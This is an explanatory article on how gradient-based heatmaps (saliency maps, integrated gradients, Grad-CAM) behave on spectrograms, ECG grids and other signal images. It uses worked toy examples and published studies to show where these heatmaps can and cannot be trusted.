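# Saliency maps, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients on spectrograms and other signal images: how far can the heatmaps be trusted?

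## What is a signal image, and what is a heatmap over one meant to show?

A signal image is a two-dimensional picture of a signal, such as a sound recording, the vibration of a machine or the electrical activity of the heart. The most common kind is the spectrogram, which shows a signal's energy with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Researchers turn signals into images so that they can directly use neural networks built for classifying images, which are mature and easy to obtain.

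A neural network doesn't explain its predictions. To look for an explanation, researchers often lay a heatmap, which many papers call an attribution map, over the input image. The heatmap scores each part of the input by its importance to one prediction. Three common methods, simple saliency maps, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, use gradients, which measure how fast the network's output changes as its input changes. A signal image is a picture only in a limited sense, but all three methods come from work on photographs.

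### From a recording to a picture

In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) study a typical case, a network that detects when a machine sounds faulty after training only on healthy machines. The recordings come from 14 types of machine, including fans, gearboxes and valves. Each lasts 6 to 18 seconds and has 16,000 samples per second. Software turns each recording into a spectrogram, and the network turns the spectrogram into a list of numbers. The further this list lies from the lists for healthy recordings, the higher the anomaly score. Buck and colleagues then run four heatmap methods on the network, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, and colour the most important times and frequencies purple.

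In Buck and colleagues' pictures, the purple is mostly at low and middle frequencies. These frequencies are also the loudest, which the researchers suggest may partly explain the pattern. An engineer who concludes from the purple that the network relies on the hum of the motor may therefore be mistaken.

McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, describe how software builds a spectrogram. It cuts the recording into short frames, usually of 10 to 30 milliseconds. It multiplies each frame by a window function, a curve that falls to zero or nearly zero at both ends, because an abrupt cut would add frequencies that the sound does not contain. The frames overlap, so that whatever the window suppresses at the edge of one frame counts fully in the next. A Fourier transform then measures how much of each frequency the frame contains:

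S(m, k) = | Σₙ w(n) · x(mH + n) · e^(−2πikn/N) |

In this formula, x is the recording, w the window, N the number of samples in a frame, H the step from one frame to the next, m the frame number and k the frequency number. The vertical bars mean taking the magnitude, which keeps the strength of each frequency and discards its phase (the position of the wave within its cycle). Each frame yields one column of the picture. With 30-millisecond frames and 10-millisecond steps, ten seconds of Buck and colleagues' audio would give 998 columns of 241 pixels, one pixel for every 33 Hz from 0 to 8,000 Hz. Longer frames separate frequencies more finely but blur the timing, so the frame length limits how exactly any heatmap can locate a click or a tone.

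Buck and colleagues' network takes these magnitudes as they are. Many others take a mel-spectrogram, whose frequency bins follow human hearing. Each bin adds up the energy under a triangular filter, and the filters sit at even distances on the mel scale:

mel = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

On the mel scale, the band from 0 to 1,000 Hz spans 1,000 mels, while the band from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz spans only about 138. In a picture that reaches up to 8,000 Hz, the lowest 1,000 Hz fill more than a third of the height, whereas they would fill an eighth if frequencies were evenly spaced. A heatmap patch near the bottom of the picture therefore covers a narrower range of frequencies than a patch of the same size near the top.

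The last common step is to take a logarithm, which converts magnitudes to decibels. Every 20 decibels represent a factor of ten, so a scale from −100 to 0 dB covers magnitudes that differ by a factor of 100,000, and faint background noise becomes visible. The logarithm also changes the meaning of zero from silence in a plain magnitude spectrogram to the loudest possible sound on this decibel scale. This matters for integrated gradients, which need a reference input, called a baseline, to represent "no signal".

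Shinya, Ueno and colleagues (2025), in *Listening deeper*, used mel-spectrograms of 6,523 cries from 131 infants to tell the cries of preterm babies from those of babies born at term. The spectrograms had 128 mel bins and used frames of 1,024 samples (about 46 milliseconds) with a step of 256. They saved the spectrograms as colour pictures of 200 by 300 pixels and fed them to VGG16, a network pretrained on photographs.

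A wavelet scalogram, like a spectrogram, has a time axis, but it compares the signal with stretched and squeezed copies of one short wave instead of dividing it into fixed frames. The squeezed copies locate brief, high-frequency events precisely in time, and the stretched copies distinguish low frequencies that are close together. *Spatially Encoding Temporal Correlations to Classify Temporal Data Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) introduced the Gramian angular field, which rescales a signal of n values to lie between −1 and 1 and treats each value as the cosine of an angle. It then fills an n-by-n grid in which the pixel in row i and column j is the cosine of the sum of angles i and j. Time runs down the diagonal from the top left, and every pixel off the diagonal depends on the signal at two moments, so a bright patch there points to a pair of moments.

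An electrocardiogram (ECG) image can be the trace a doctor would see on paper. The network in *Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification* takes such drawings as input, in several page layouts. Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals*, instead arrange the voltages in a grid of 200 time steps by 12 leads. Each lead is one view of the heart's voltage from electrodes on the body. One axis of the grid lists the leads, in an order set by convention.

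### How a signal image differs from a photograph

A cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a photograph, and image networks exploit this by applying the same small filters everywhere. Wyse (2017), in *Audio spectrogram representations for processing with Convolutional Neural Networks*, points out that on a spectrogram with evenly spaced frequencies this holds only along the time axis. A door slam is the same sound whether it comes two or eight seconds into a recording, but moving a sound along the frequency axis can change what it is. *Pruning vs XNOR-Net* (2021) gives the example of an adult voice that may become a child's when its frequencies move upwards. Changing the size of a shape can also matter more than it does in a photograph. An enlarged cat just looks nearer, while an enlarged shape on a spectrogram is a longer sound with a wider range of frequencies, and may be a different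 sound.

Objects in a photograph hide one another, so nearly every pixel belongs to one object. Wyse calls sounds "transparent". A motor and a voice can both put energy into the same pixel, and a heatmap that marks this pixel doesn't show which one mattered. (The sound waves add, not the pixel values, so two sounds of the same frequency can cancel each other.) A single sound also spreads across the picture. A sung note consists of a fundamental frequency and a series of overtones, which appear as separate stripes, while the pixels of a visible object mostly lie side by side.

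Colour has no fixed meaning either, because the plotting software assigns it. McLoughlin and colleagues note that MATLAB, a widely used package, changed its default colour scale in 2014. So the same recording could produce different input for a network that reads red, green and blue. The researchers see no logical justification for feeding coloured spectrograms to a network, although the network can learn to handle them.

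Wyse used a network trained on photographs to blend the style of one sound with the content of another. The results were much less convincing than they are for pictures, which Wyse tentatively attributed to the differences above. But Shinya and colleagues classified 92.4% of the infants correctly using VGG16 with its photographic weights unchanged and only a few new layers trained on top. Filters learned from photographs evidently extract enough from a spectrogram to classify it, though this result doesn't show whether explanation methods developed for photographs transfer equally well.

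### What the scores in a heatmap refer to

The network of Ragonesi and colleagues locates an abnormal electrical pathway in the heart by choosing among 24 regions. The data are 8,842 simulated ECGs from a computer model of one person's heart. The first layer contains filters, which are small grids of weights. Each filter slides over the image, multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. The sums from all positions form a feature map, an image that is bright wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Two more such layers detect combinations of these patterns. The network then averages each final feature map into one number and combines these numbers, with further weights, into 24 class scores, one per region.

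A class score, or logit, can be any number, positive or negative. A final formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for all kinds of data, defines heatmaps on the class score. The probability of a class is less suitable because it can rise just because other classes' scores fall. Buck and colleagues' network has no fault classes, so the anomaly score takes the place of the class score.

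The gradient at a pixel measures how fast the class score changes as that pixel gets brighter. If brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the gradient is about 3. If the score falls by 0.03 instead, the gradient is about −3. The simplest saliency map, the gradient map, plots this number for every pixel. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight feature maps, then adds the maps together. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

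### Faithfulness, plausibility, stability and localisation

People use "quality" to cover several requirements for a heatmap. Sarpong and Commey treat these separately because a heatmap can do well on one and badly on another.

Faithfulness is how well the heatmap matches what the network's output depends on. Plausibility is how sensible it looks to a person. Stability is how little it changes when the input changes slightly. Localisation is how well the highlighted region matches a region people have marked as relevant, such as the seconds in which a patient stutters.

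Suppose that a worn bearing whines at 3,000 Hz, and that all the recordings of worn bearings come from a room with a 100 Hz hum. A network trained on them may learn to detect the hum instead of the whine. If it does, a heatmap that highlights the whine would be unfaithful, even if it looked right to an engineer, matched an expert's annotation and stayed the same from one recording to the next. A faithful heatmap would highlight the hum. It would look wrong, but it would be more useful because it would expose the fault in the data. Stability on its own is even weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable.

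Plausibility and localisation are comparatively easy to assess, because a person can look at the map or compare it with an annotation. Faithfulness is harder to assess, because there is no ground truth for what a network uses. Sarpong and Commey list several tests for it, which are not equivalent. A common test is to remove the highest-scoring parts of the input and record how far the output falls.

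Averaged over all correctly classified infant cries, Shinya and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps were brightest in the first and last fifths of the cry and mostly below 1,024 Hz. The researchers found this plausible because the beginnings and ends of utterances also carry much information in adult speech. In a separate test, they shuffled the time axis of every picture and retrained the network, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 83.2%. This is good evidence that the order of events in a cry carries information about prematurity. It is weaker evidence for the heatmap, because the retrained network is a different one and the shuffling did not single out the beginnings and ends.

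### Comparing two heatmaps

Questions about stability, and about whether two methods agree, call for a number that says how alike two heatmaps are. One option is the Spearman rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and compares only their order. Buck and colleagues use it on five frequency bands, each 1,600 Hz wide, to compare a heatmap with the effect of removing each band. The same formula can compare two heatmaps. With invented scores:

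| Band (Hz) | Heatmap A | Rank | Heatmap B | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,600 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,600–3,200 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| 3,200–4,800 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.10 | 4 | 1 |
| 4,800–6,400 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.20 | 3 | 1 |
| 6,400–8,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |

The correlation is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the last column and n is the number of bands. Here that is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and values near 0 mean no relation. With only five bands, 0.8 is modest evidence of agreement, because 8 of the 120 possible orders score at least that high, so a random order would do so one time in fifteen.

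Cosine similarity treats each heatmap as an arrow in a space with one dimension per pixel (or band) and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 0.93 for A and B, but 0.85 for A and a flat map that gives every band 0.2. When all scores are positive, a high cosine can therefore be weak evidence that two heatmaps agree.

The overlap of the top-scoring pixels is the share of them that two maps have in common. It depends heavily on the cut-off. Maps A and B have the same top two bands in opposite order, so they overlap fully when the cut-off is two bands and not at all when it is one.

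Structural similarity comes from research on image quality. It moves a small window over both maps and compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. Identical maps score 1. It is the only one of the four measures that depends on which pixels are neighbours. It treats the two axes alike, which suits photographs better than spectrograms.

Researchers sometimes combine measures of heatmap similarity. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) compares the heatmaps of a sound before and after a small manipulation by averaging their cosine similarity and top-10 overlap. The shift is 1 minus this average, so a cosine of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.5 give a shift of 0.3. The shift is counted only if the predicted class stays the same, and is weighted less if the manipulation harms the sound quality.

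### Who uses the heatmaps, and who can read them

The best overview of any single field of signals is *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a systematic review by Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues (2026). It covers studies up to February 2025 that tried to explain deep learning models applied to patients' voices, for instance in Parkinson's disease, schizophrenia or brain injury. Of the 30 studies included, seven used gradient-based heatmaps, and five of these used Grad-CAM.

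The review lists several purposes for explanations of this kind: helping developers find errors and cues that the network should not be using, checking that a model suits its clinical task, justifying a single decision to a doctor or patient, satisfying regulators, and discovering new signs of a disease. Discovering new signs is the most demanding use of a heatmap. In one study, Grad-CAM maps emphasised frequencies below 2,000 Hz in schizophrenia, which the study interpreted as a possible sign of articulation errors. To support that interpretation, the heatmap must be faithful and the network must have learned the disease rather than some quirk of the recordings.

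Only seven of the 30 studies checked their explanations against external data or annotations. Six used external data, and one used annotations by people without clinical training. Two of the seven used gradient-based heatmaps, and one of those, on voice disorders, found no consistent pattern. Ten studies relied on a narrative comparison with earlier literature, which tests whether an explanation is plausible. None of the 30 asked clinicians to formally evaluate the explanations.

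Many clinicians may also be unable to read a spectrogram. Speech-language pathologists and audiologists learn to, as Ebraheem and colleagues note, but most other doctors do not. Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Diagrammatization* about the diagnosis of heart murmurs, where students learn to draw a murmur's loudness over time and rarely meet a frequency axis. They showed seven medical students an AI system's diagnoses with different explanations. The students trusted the system in 5 of 13 trials when the explanation was a Grad-CAM heatmap on a spectrogram, and in 12 of 14 when it was a murmur diagram of the kind they knew from their training.

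The study was small, and the researchers had proposed the diagrams themselves. Every diagnosis the students saw was correct, so the study could not show whether either explanation helps people catch mistakes. One student had never come across this kind of explanation before but found it "quite intuitive after brief introduction", so unfamiliarity was not always a lasting obstacle.

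## How do the three methods compute their heatmaps?

An invented network with two inputs is enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose that it detects whether a machine is running from the energy in a low frequency band, x₁, and a high one, x₂. Its class score is

S = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The score rises with the total energy up to a maximum of 1, so either band can produce the full score alone. In the recording to be explained, both bands have an energy of 1, written (1, 1), so the total is 2 and the score is 1. A heatmap of this recording consists of two numbers, one per band, and their values depend on the method.

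### The gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed gradient maps for a network trained on 1.2 million photographs. They started from the simplest kind of score, a weighted sum of the pixels, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is far more complicated. But close to any one input a weighted sum approximates it, just as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. The weights of this approximation are the gradients:

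Gᵢ = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

To compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, software first runs the picture through the network to get the score. It then works backwards from the score, layer by layer, multiplying by how strongly each layer's output responds to its input. One backward pass gives the gradients for all pixels, so the method is fast.

Simonyan and colleagues plotted the absolute value of each gradient and, for colour pictures, kept the largest value across the three colour channels. The absolute value hides whether more brightness would raise or lower the score. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that taking the absolute value gives clearer maps for photographs, possibly because an object can be lighter or darker than its background. They considered the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Spectrograms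 are probably more like the digits, since a sound normally adds energy to the background, so there is a good case for keeping the sign.

For the recording (1, 1), the gradient map is (0, 0), which is correct for small changes because making either band slightly louder or quieter leaves the score at 1. But silencing both bands takes the score to 0, so the map doesn't show that the bands matter. This problem is usually called saturation. A quieter recording, (0.3, 0.3), has a lower score but a gradient map of (1, 1), so a gradient map can fade as the evidence gets stronger.

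Gradient maps have missed obvious features in real signals too. Bandstra, Curtis and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining machine-learning models for gamma-ray detection and identification*, describe an earlier study of networks that identify radioactive isotopes from gamma-ray spectra, which are one-dimensional plots of the number of rays detected at each energy. The gradient map clearly marked caesium-137's characteristic peak at 662 keV but showed nothing at americium-241's strong line at 60 keV. Saturation could produce such a result, but Bandstra and colleagues do not identify the cause.

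Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the gradient fluctuates sharply between inputs that look identical to a person. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to n copies of the input and averages the gradient maps:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) · Σ Gᵢ(x + noise)

Judging by eye, they recommended about 50 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range from the darkest to the brightest pixel. They chose these settings using photographs. On a spectrogram scaled from −100 to 0 dB, 10% means adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 dB to every pixel. On a plain magnitude spectrogram, it means noise only 20 dB below the loudest sound, which would bury most of the detail.

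SmoothGrad doesn't prevent saturation. If the noise in each band has a standard deviation of 0.2, only about 1 in 5,000 noisy copies of (1, 1) has a total energy below 1, so the averaged map is still almost (0, 0). Smoothing makes more difference at (1, 0), where the score is about to level off. There the gradient map flips between (1, 1) and (0, 0) at the slightest change in energy, while SmoothGrad gives a steady (0.5, 0.5).

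### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed integrated gradients partly to deal with saturation. They illustrated the problem with a one-band version of the network above, whose score is min(1, x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the score rises from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at 2 is zero. Their solution was to collect gradients all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x:

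IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ at [x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, software creates a series of images that change from baseline to input in equal steps, computes the gradient map of each and averages the maps. It then multiplies the average at each pixel by the difference between input and baseline. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates these two factors. A pixel can get a high score because the network responds strongly to it or because its value is far from the baseline value.

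With silence, (0, 0), as the baseline, the path to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α). The gradient is (1, 1) along the first half of the path and (0, 0) once the total energy exceeds 1, so its average is (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying by each band's difference from the baseline, which is 1, leaves this unchanged. Relative to silence, each band therefore receives half the credit for the score. Removing just one band would still leave the score at 1, so a band's share of the credit is not the amount the score would drop without it.

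If the low band is a steady hum that is always present, the baseline can be (1, 0). The total energy is then at least 1 everywhere on the path, so adding the high band never changes the score, and the high band gets 0. The hum also gets 0 because it is the same in the recording and the baseline. The heatmap (0, 0) means that the recording scores no higher than the hum alone. The hum is still important, since it produces the score.

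Both heatmaps are correct, but they refer to different comparisons. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) mentions that an explicit baseline may be useful because it makes clear which question the heatmap is about. This advantage is lost if a paper shows the heatmap without reporting the baseline.

Credit also depends on loudness. For the recording (2, 1) and a silent baseline, integrated gradients gives (0.67, 0.33). The low band gets twice as much credit as the high band because it is twice as loud, although either band alone would be enough for the full score.

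### What completeness guarantees

The scores of integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the class score of the input and that of the baseline:

Σ IGᵢ = S(x) − S(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In the example, the scores add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 − 0 with silence as the baseline and 0 + 0 = 1 − 1 with the hum as the baseline. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM lack this property, so their scores are not shares of the change in the model's output.

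Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and completeness provides a way to check the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, and they advise adding steps if the error is larger. With 20 steps, their formula gives the recording (1, 1) scores of 0.45 and 0.45, a total that is 10% too low. With 300 steps, the error is under 1%. *CardioLoom* (2026), a study of a network that reads ECG waveforms, made this check with 128 points on the path from an all-zero ECG.

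*Enhancing the analysis of murine neonatal ultrasonic vocalizations* (2024), which studied spectrograms of young mice's calls, combined integrated gradients with SmoothGrad. It used 50 steps for each of five noisy copies of a spectrogram, so each heatmap required 250 gradient maps.

A correct sum is weak evidence that the individual scores are right. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a heatmap has as many unknown scores as the input has features, while the prediction supplies only one number to divide among them. Infinitely many heatmaps therefore have the correct sum. For example, if the path from silence to (1, 1) raises the low band to 1 before raising the high band, the same calculation gives (1, 0), and reversing the order gives (0, 1), which is also complete.

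Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only path that always gives interchangeable features equal credit when they have equal values. This is a sensible convention for dividing credit, but there are others. The Shapley value, for example, averages each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. The two methods agree on (0.5, 0.5) here but can differ elsewhere. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), starting from zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole score to the first feature, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues give this example and concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

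### What counts as "no signal"?

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline. It shows no objects, and the class score is usually close to zero. Black is also the number zero, so it is easy to carry the habit over to signals and use an input of all zeros. What zero stands for then depends on how the researcher scaled the signal:

| Input to the network | What an all-zero input means | Where silence lies |
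|---|---|---|
| Plain magnitudes | Silence | 0 |
| Decibels from −100 to 0 | The loudest possible sound everywhere | −100 |
| The same decibels, minus a mean of −60 and divided by a standard deviation of 20 | Average loudness everywhere | −2 |
| Colour picture in viridis, a common scale from dark purple to yellow | Black, which the scale does not contain | Dark purple |
| ECG voltages | A flat line, as from a stopped heart or a loose electrode | Same as zero |

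On a decibel spectrogram, a baseline of zero can make integrated gradients score faint noise higher than a loud tone. Noise at −95 dB is 95 units from the baseline, while a tone at −5 dB is only 5 units from it. If the network's average gradient is equally large for both, the noise gets 19 times the tone's score.

Average loudness is a more defensible reference, but it may not be realistic. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that the mean of many states may be a state that never occurs, which can be a problem for a network trained only on real states. Likewise, averaging a thousand spectrograms of a machine gives a blurred image that no machine produces.

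Even with the scale set correctly, a straight path from silence can pass through unrealistic spectrograms. If a tone is 60 dB above the noise, turning down the recording's volume keeps that gap, but halfway along a straight path from silence on a decibel scale, the gap is only 30 dB. *TIMING* (2025) raises a related objection for networks that take the raw signal. A path from zero shrinks the whole signal at once, and the network may never have been trained on such inputs. *TIMING* instead shrinks some randomly chosen segments, leaves the others intact, and averages over many such choices.

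The other drawback is that a pixel equal to the baseline always scores zero, so with a silent baseline the heatmap can't show that a network uses silence as evidence. Smilkov and colleagues note that, if black is zero, multiplying by the pixel values can never highlight a black ball on a white background. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) found that a zero baseline mostly failed to highlight dark objects in photographs. Likewise, if a network detects stuttering from the pauses between syllables, integrated gradients with a silent baseline scores those pauses zero.

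A change of units can also alter the map. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) added a constant to every pixel of handwritten digits and used a network that compensated for it. The predictions stayed the same, but the integrated gradients map changed with some baselines but not others. The same happens in the two-band network if 1 is added to both energies, so that the recording (2, 1) becomes (3, 2), and the network subtracts it again. With zero as the baseline, the heatmap changes from (0.67, 0.33) to (1.8, 1.2), and the low band's share of the credit falls from 67% to 60%. Zero now stands for an energy of −1, which is impossible. Moving the baseline to (1, 1), which is silence on the new scale, restores the original heatmap.

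Researchers have tried several alternatives. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) uses a resting ECG, so the heatmap refers to the difference from rest. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of detecting depression from electrical brain activity (EEG), tries both zeros and random noise that matches the mean and variance of the training data but has none of its patterns over time.

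Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline pixel by pixel. For the machine sounds of Buck and colleagues, a recording of the same machine working normally would be a good baseline in one respect, because the task is to detect abnormal operation. However, if the valve clicks at slightly different times in the two recordings, every click counts as a difference.

Kawai, Tachikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification*, tried to remove the need to choose a baseline. They estimate Shapley values for one EEG recording, subtract its integrated gradients computed from a zero baseline, and add the difference to the heatmaps of all other recordings. In theory, this works if each channel contributes to the score separately, because moving the baseline then shifts a channel's contribution by a fixed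 amount. It doesn't work for the two-band network, where the bands share one ceiling. Kawai and colleagues also judged their heatmaps by how well they matched Shapley estimates, which favours a method corrected with those estimates.

The baseline's practical effect is clearest on photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 photographs. Integrated gradients had a faithfulness score of 0.16 with a black image, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

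### Blurring the picture instead

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replace the fade from a baseline with a gradual sharpening. Their method, Blur Integrated Gradients, starts from a picture so blurred that it holds no recognisable pattern and ends at the original:

BlurIG = ∫ (∂S/∂L) · (∂L/∂α) dα, from α = ∞ to α = 0

L is the picture at blur level α. At every level, the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel and adds up the products. The main argument for blurring is that it only destroys structure, since Gaussian blur cannot make any peak higher or any dip deeper. By contrast, a path that starts from random noise can contain accidental shapes, and the heatmap may then mark features that the original picture lacks.

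Xu and colleagues tested the method mostly on photographs and eye scans, but also on a sound classifier trained on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled clips. The classifier takes 0.96 seconds of sound at a time as a log-mel spectrogram of 96 time steps by 64 frequency bins. As they blurred the spectrogram of a violin, the most probable label changed from violin to synthesizer, singing bowl, sine wave and finally silence. This order is reasonable because each sound is smoother than the one before, and it suggests that the network can handle the blurred spectrograms along the path.

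The network labelled the recording both "violin" and "music", but the two heatmaps differed. For "violin", the scores in the upper half of the spectrogram were positive in total and those in the lower half negative, in a ratio of about 19 to 1. For "music", the signs were reversed. Xu and colleagues had expected the maps to match because they assumed the network detected music by detecting the violin. They found a similar pattern across seven violin recordings. The pattern is interesting, but they didn't filter out the high or low frequencies to test whether the two class scores changed as the heatmaps implied.

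Blur Integrated Gradients does not require choosing a baseline, but it still compares the recording with blurred versions of itself, which can hide what a network uses. Blurring the recording (1, 1) does not change it, because both bands have the same energy. The heatmap is therefore (0, 0), although the score depends entirely on energy. The method suits networks that recognise shapes in a spectrogram, but it can fail to show that a network responds mainly to loudness. Sarpong and Commey point out in their survey that every heatmap method depends on assumptions like these, so studies should report them with the heatmap.

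### Heatmaps over frequencies for networks that take waveforms

When a network takes the raw waveform as input, ordinary integrated gradients scores moments in time. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) show in *Time series saliency maps* that these scores can be uninformative. They built a small network by hand to tell waves of around 1 Hz from waves of around 4 Hz. It has two filters, one passing frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other passing those above. Integrated gradients marked points at regular intervals along the wave, which gives little idea of what the network does.

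Their extension computes the scores in a different description of the same signal. Suppose that a Fourier transform turns the waveform into components zᵢ. Software can run the transform backwards, from components to waveform, and treat this step as an extra first layer of the network. The components become the input, and integrated gradients applies to them. Fourier components are complex numbers, with a real part p and an imaginary part q that together encode strength and phase, so the formula adds the contributions of both parts:

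IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ [ (∂S/∂pᵢ) · (pᵢ − p′ᵢ) + (∂S/∂qᵢ) · (qᵢ − q′ᵢ) ] dα

Completeness still holds. For a pure wave and one filter, Kechris and colleagues proved that the whole score is assigned to the wave's frequency and equals a·b/π, where a is the wave's amplitude and b is the filter's gain at that frequency. Their proof is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking heatmap because they knew exactly how the network worked.

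They also applied the method to a network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor on the wrist. In one sample, with an error of less than one beat per minute, the heatmap marked the true heart rate and twice that rate, as expected for a pulse. In another, with an error of 27 beats per minute, it marked frequencies unrelated to the heart. These two samples only illustrate how a frequency heatmap could flag an untrustworthy estimate.

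The method still has the baseline problem, since Kechris and colleagues used zero throughout, but it allows new baselines, such as the same recording with one component filtered out. The researcher must choose how to describe the signal, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can give clean-looking but misleading maps. The transform must also be reversible. A magnitude spectrogram omits phase, so the guarantees would not cover tracing its pixels back to a unique waveform.

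### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, looked for important regions in the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of in the pixels. They expected this layer to offer the best compromise between position and meaning. Deeper layers capture more complex patterns, but the fully connected layers at the end of many networks, which mix values from all positions, lose track of where anything is. The calculation has two steps:

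wₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the map. The first step averages the gradients over all cells to give each feature map a single weight. The second step adds up the weighted maps. ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, then removes the evidence against the class. Software enlarges the result to the size of the input and lays it on top.

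If the two-band network had one feature map that copied the two energies, its gradients at (1, 1) would be zero, so the weight would be zero and the Grad-CAM map would be (0, 0). Saturation can therefore affect Grad-CAM as much as the gradient map.

#### How coarse is the map?

Many image networks halve the picture's width and height five times, which reduces 224 by 224 pixels to 7 by 7 cells. If the picture is a spectrogram of 10 seconds and 0 to 8,000 Hz, each cell covers about 1.4 seconds by 1,140 Hz. A 50-millisecond click and a one-second rattle can therefore produce the same patch on the heatmap. Enlarging the heatmap smooths the patch's outline without making it more precise.

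On a mel scale, the lowest of the seven rows would span about 300 Hz and the highest about 2,600 Hz.

Some networks produce a finer map. VGG16, which Shinya and colleagues used for infant cries, has 14 by 14 cells in its last convolutional layer for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell would cover 570 Hz by 0.7 seconds in the example. For their pictures of 200 by 300 pixels, that layer has 12 by 18 cells. This is fine enough to support a statement about the first and last fifths of a cry, but not about a single syllable or overtone.

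Each cell also depends on a much wider area than it covers, because every layer combines neighbouring values from the one before. A cell in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 covers 16 by 16 pixels but depends on up to 196 by 196. In the example, that is 7,000 Hz by almost 9 seconds, or most of the spectrogram. The middle of this area usually affects the cell most, but a bright cell still doesn't prove that the decisive sound lies in the area it covers.

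#### What averaging the gradients does

The single weight per feature map can cause larger errors. Suppose the score is x₁, so the network ignores the high band, and the feature map again copies the energies (1, 1). The gradients are 1 for the low band and 0 for the high band, with an average of 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both energies by 0.5 and returns (0.5, 0.5), which gives the high band a positive value even though the network doesn't use it. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead would give the correct answer, (1, 0).

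Bandstra and colleagues ran into trouble with averaging on gamma-ray spectra. The low-energy end of a spectrum can contain orders of magnitude more counts than the rest, and the large gradients there dominated the average. The resulting maps looked strange. So they dropped the averaging and multiplied each gradient by the feature map's value at the same position before adding up the maps:

Modified map(i) = ReLU( Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i) · Aₖ(i) )

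This made the maps easier to understand, which makes them more plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful. Plain magnitude spectrograms have a similarly wide range, so they could have the same problem. Converting to decibels compresses the range and may reduce the problem, but the gamma-ray study doesn't test that.

Photographs provide better evidence against averaging. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (IJCAI 2025), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau presented a version of VGG16 that cannot use the bottom of a picture. They permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the lowest 9 of the 14 rows of the final feature maps to the rest of the network. The cells in the remaining five rows draw on large areas of the picture, so this put only the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows out of reach. The network still chose the right one of 1,000 classes for 66.5% of photographs,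 compared with 71.5% without this restriction.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made pictures with one object in the usable part and another of the same class in the unusable part. They tested eight Grad-CAM-family methods and measured how much of each heatmap lay in the unusable part. To do this, they took the square root of the sum of squared scores there, as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole map. The correct value is 0%, and a uniform map would score 49%. Grad-CAM scored about 22% on both sets of pictures, and the other methods that failed scored between 19% and 56%. Only HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient, scored 0%. Apart from the final ReLU, it uses the same formula as Bandstra and colleagues' modification.

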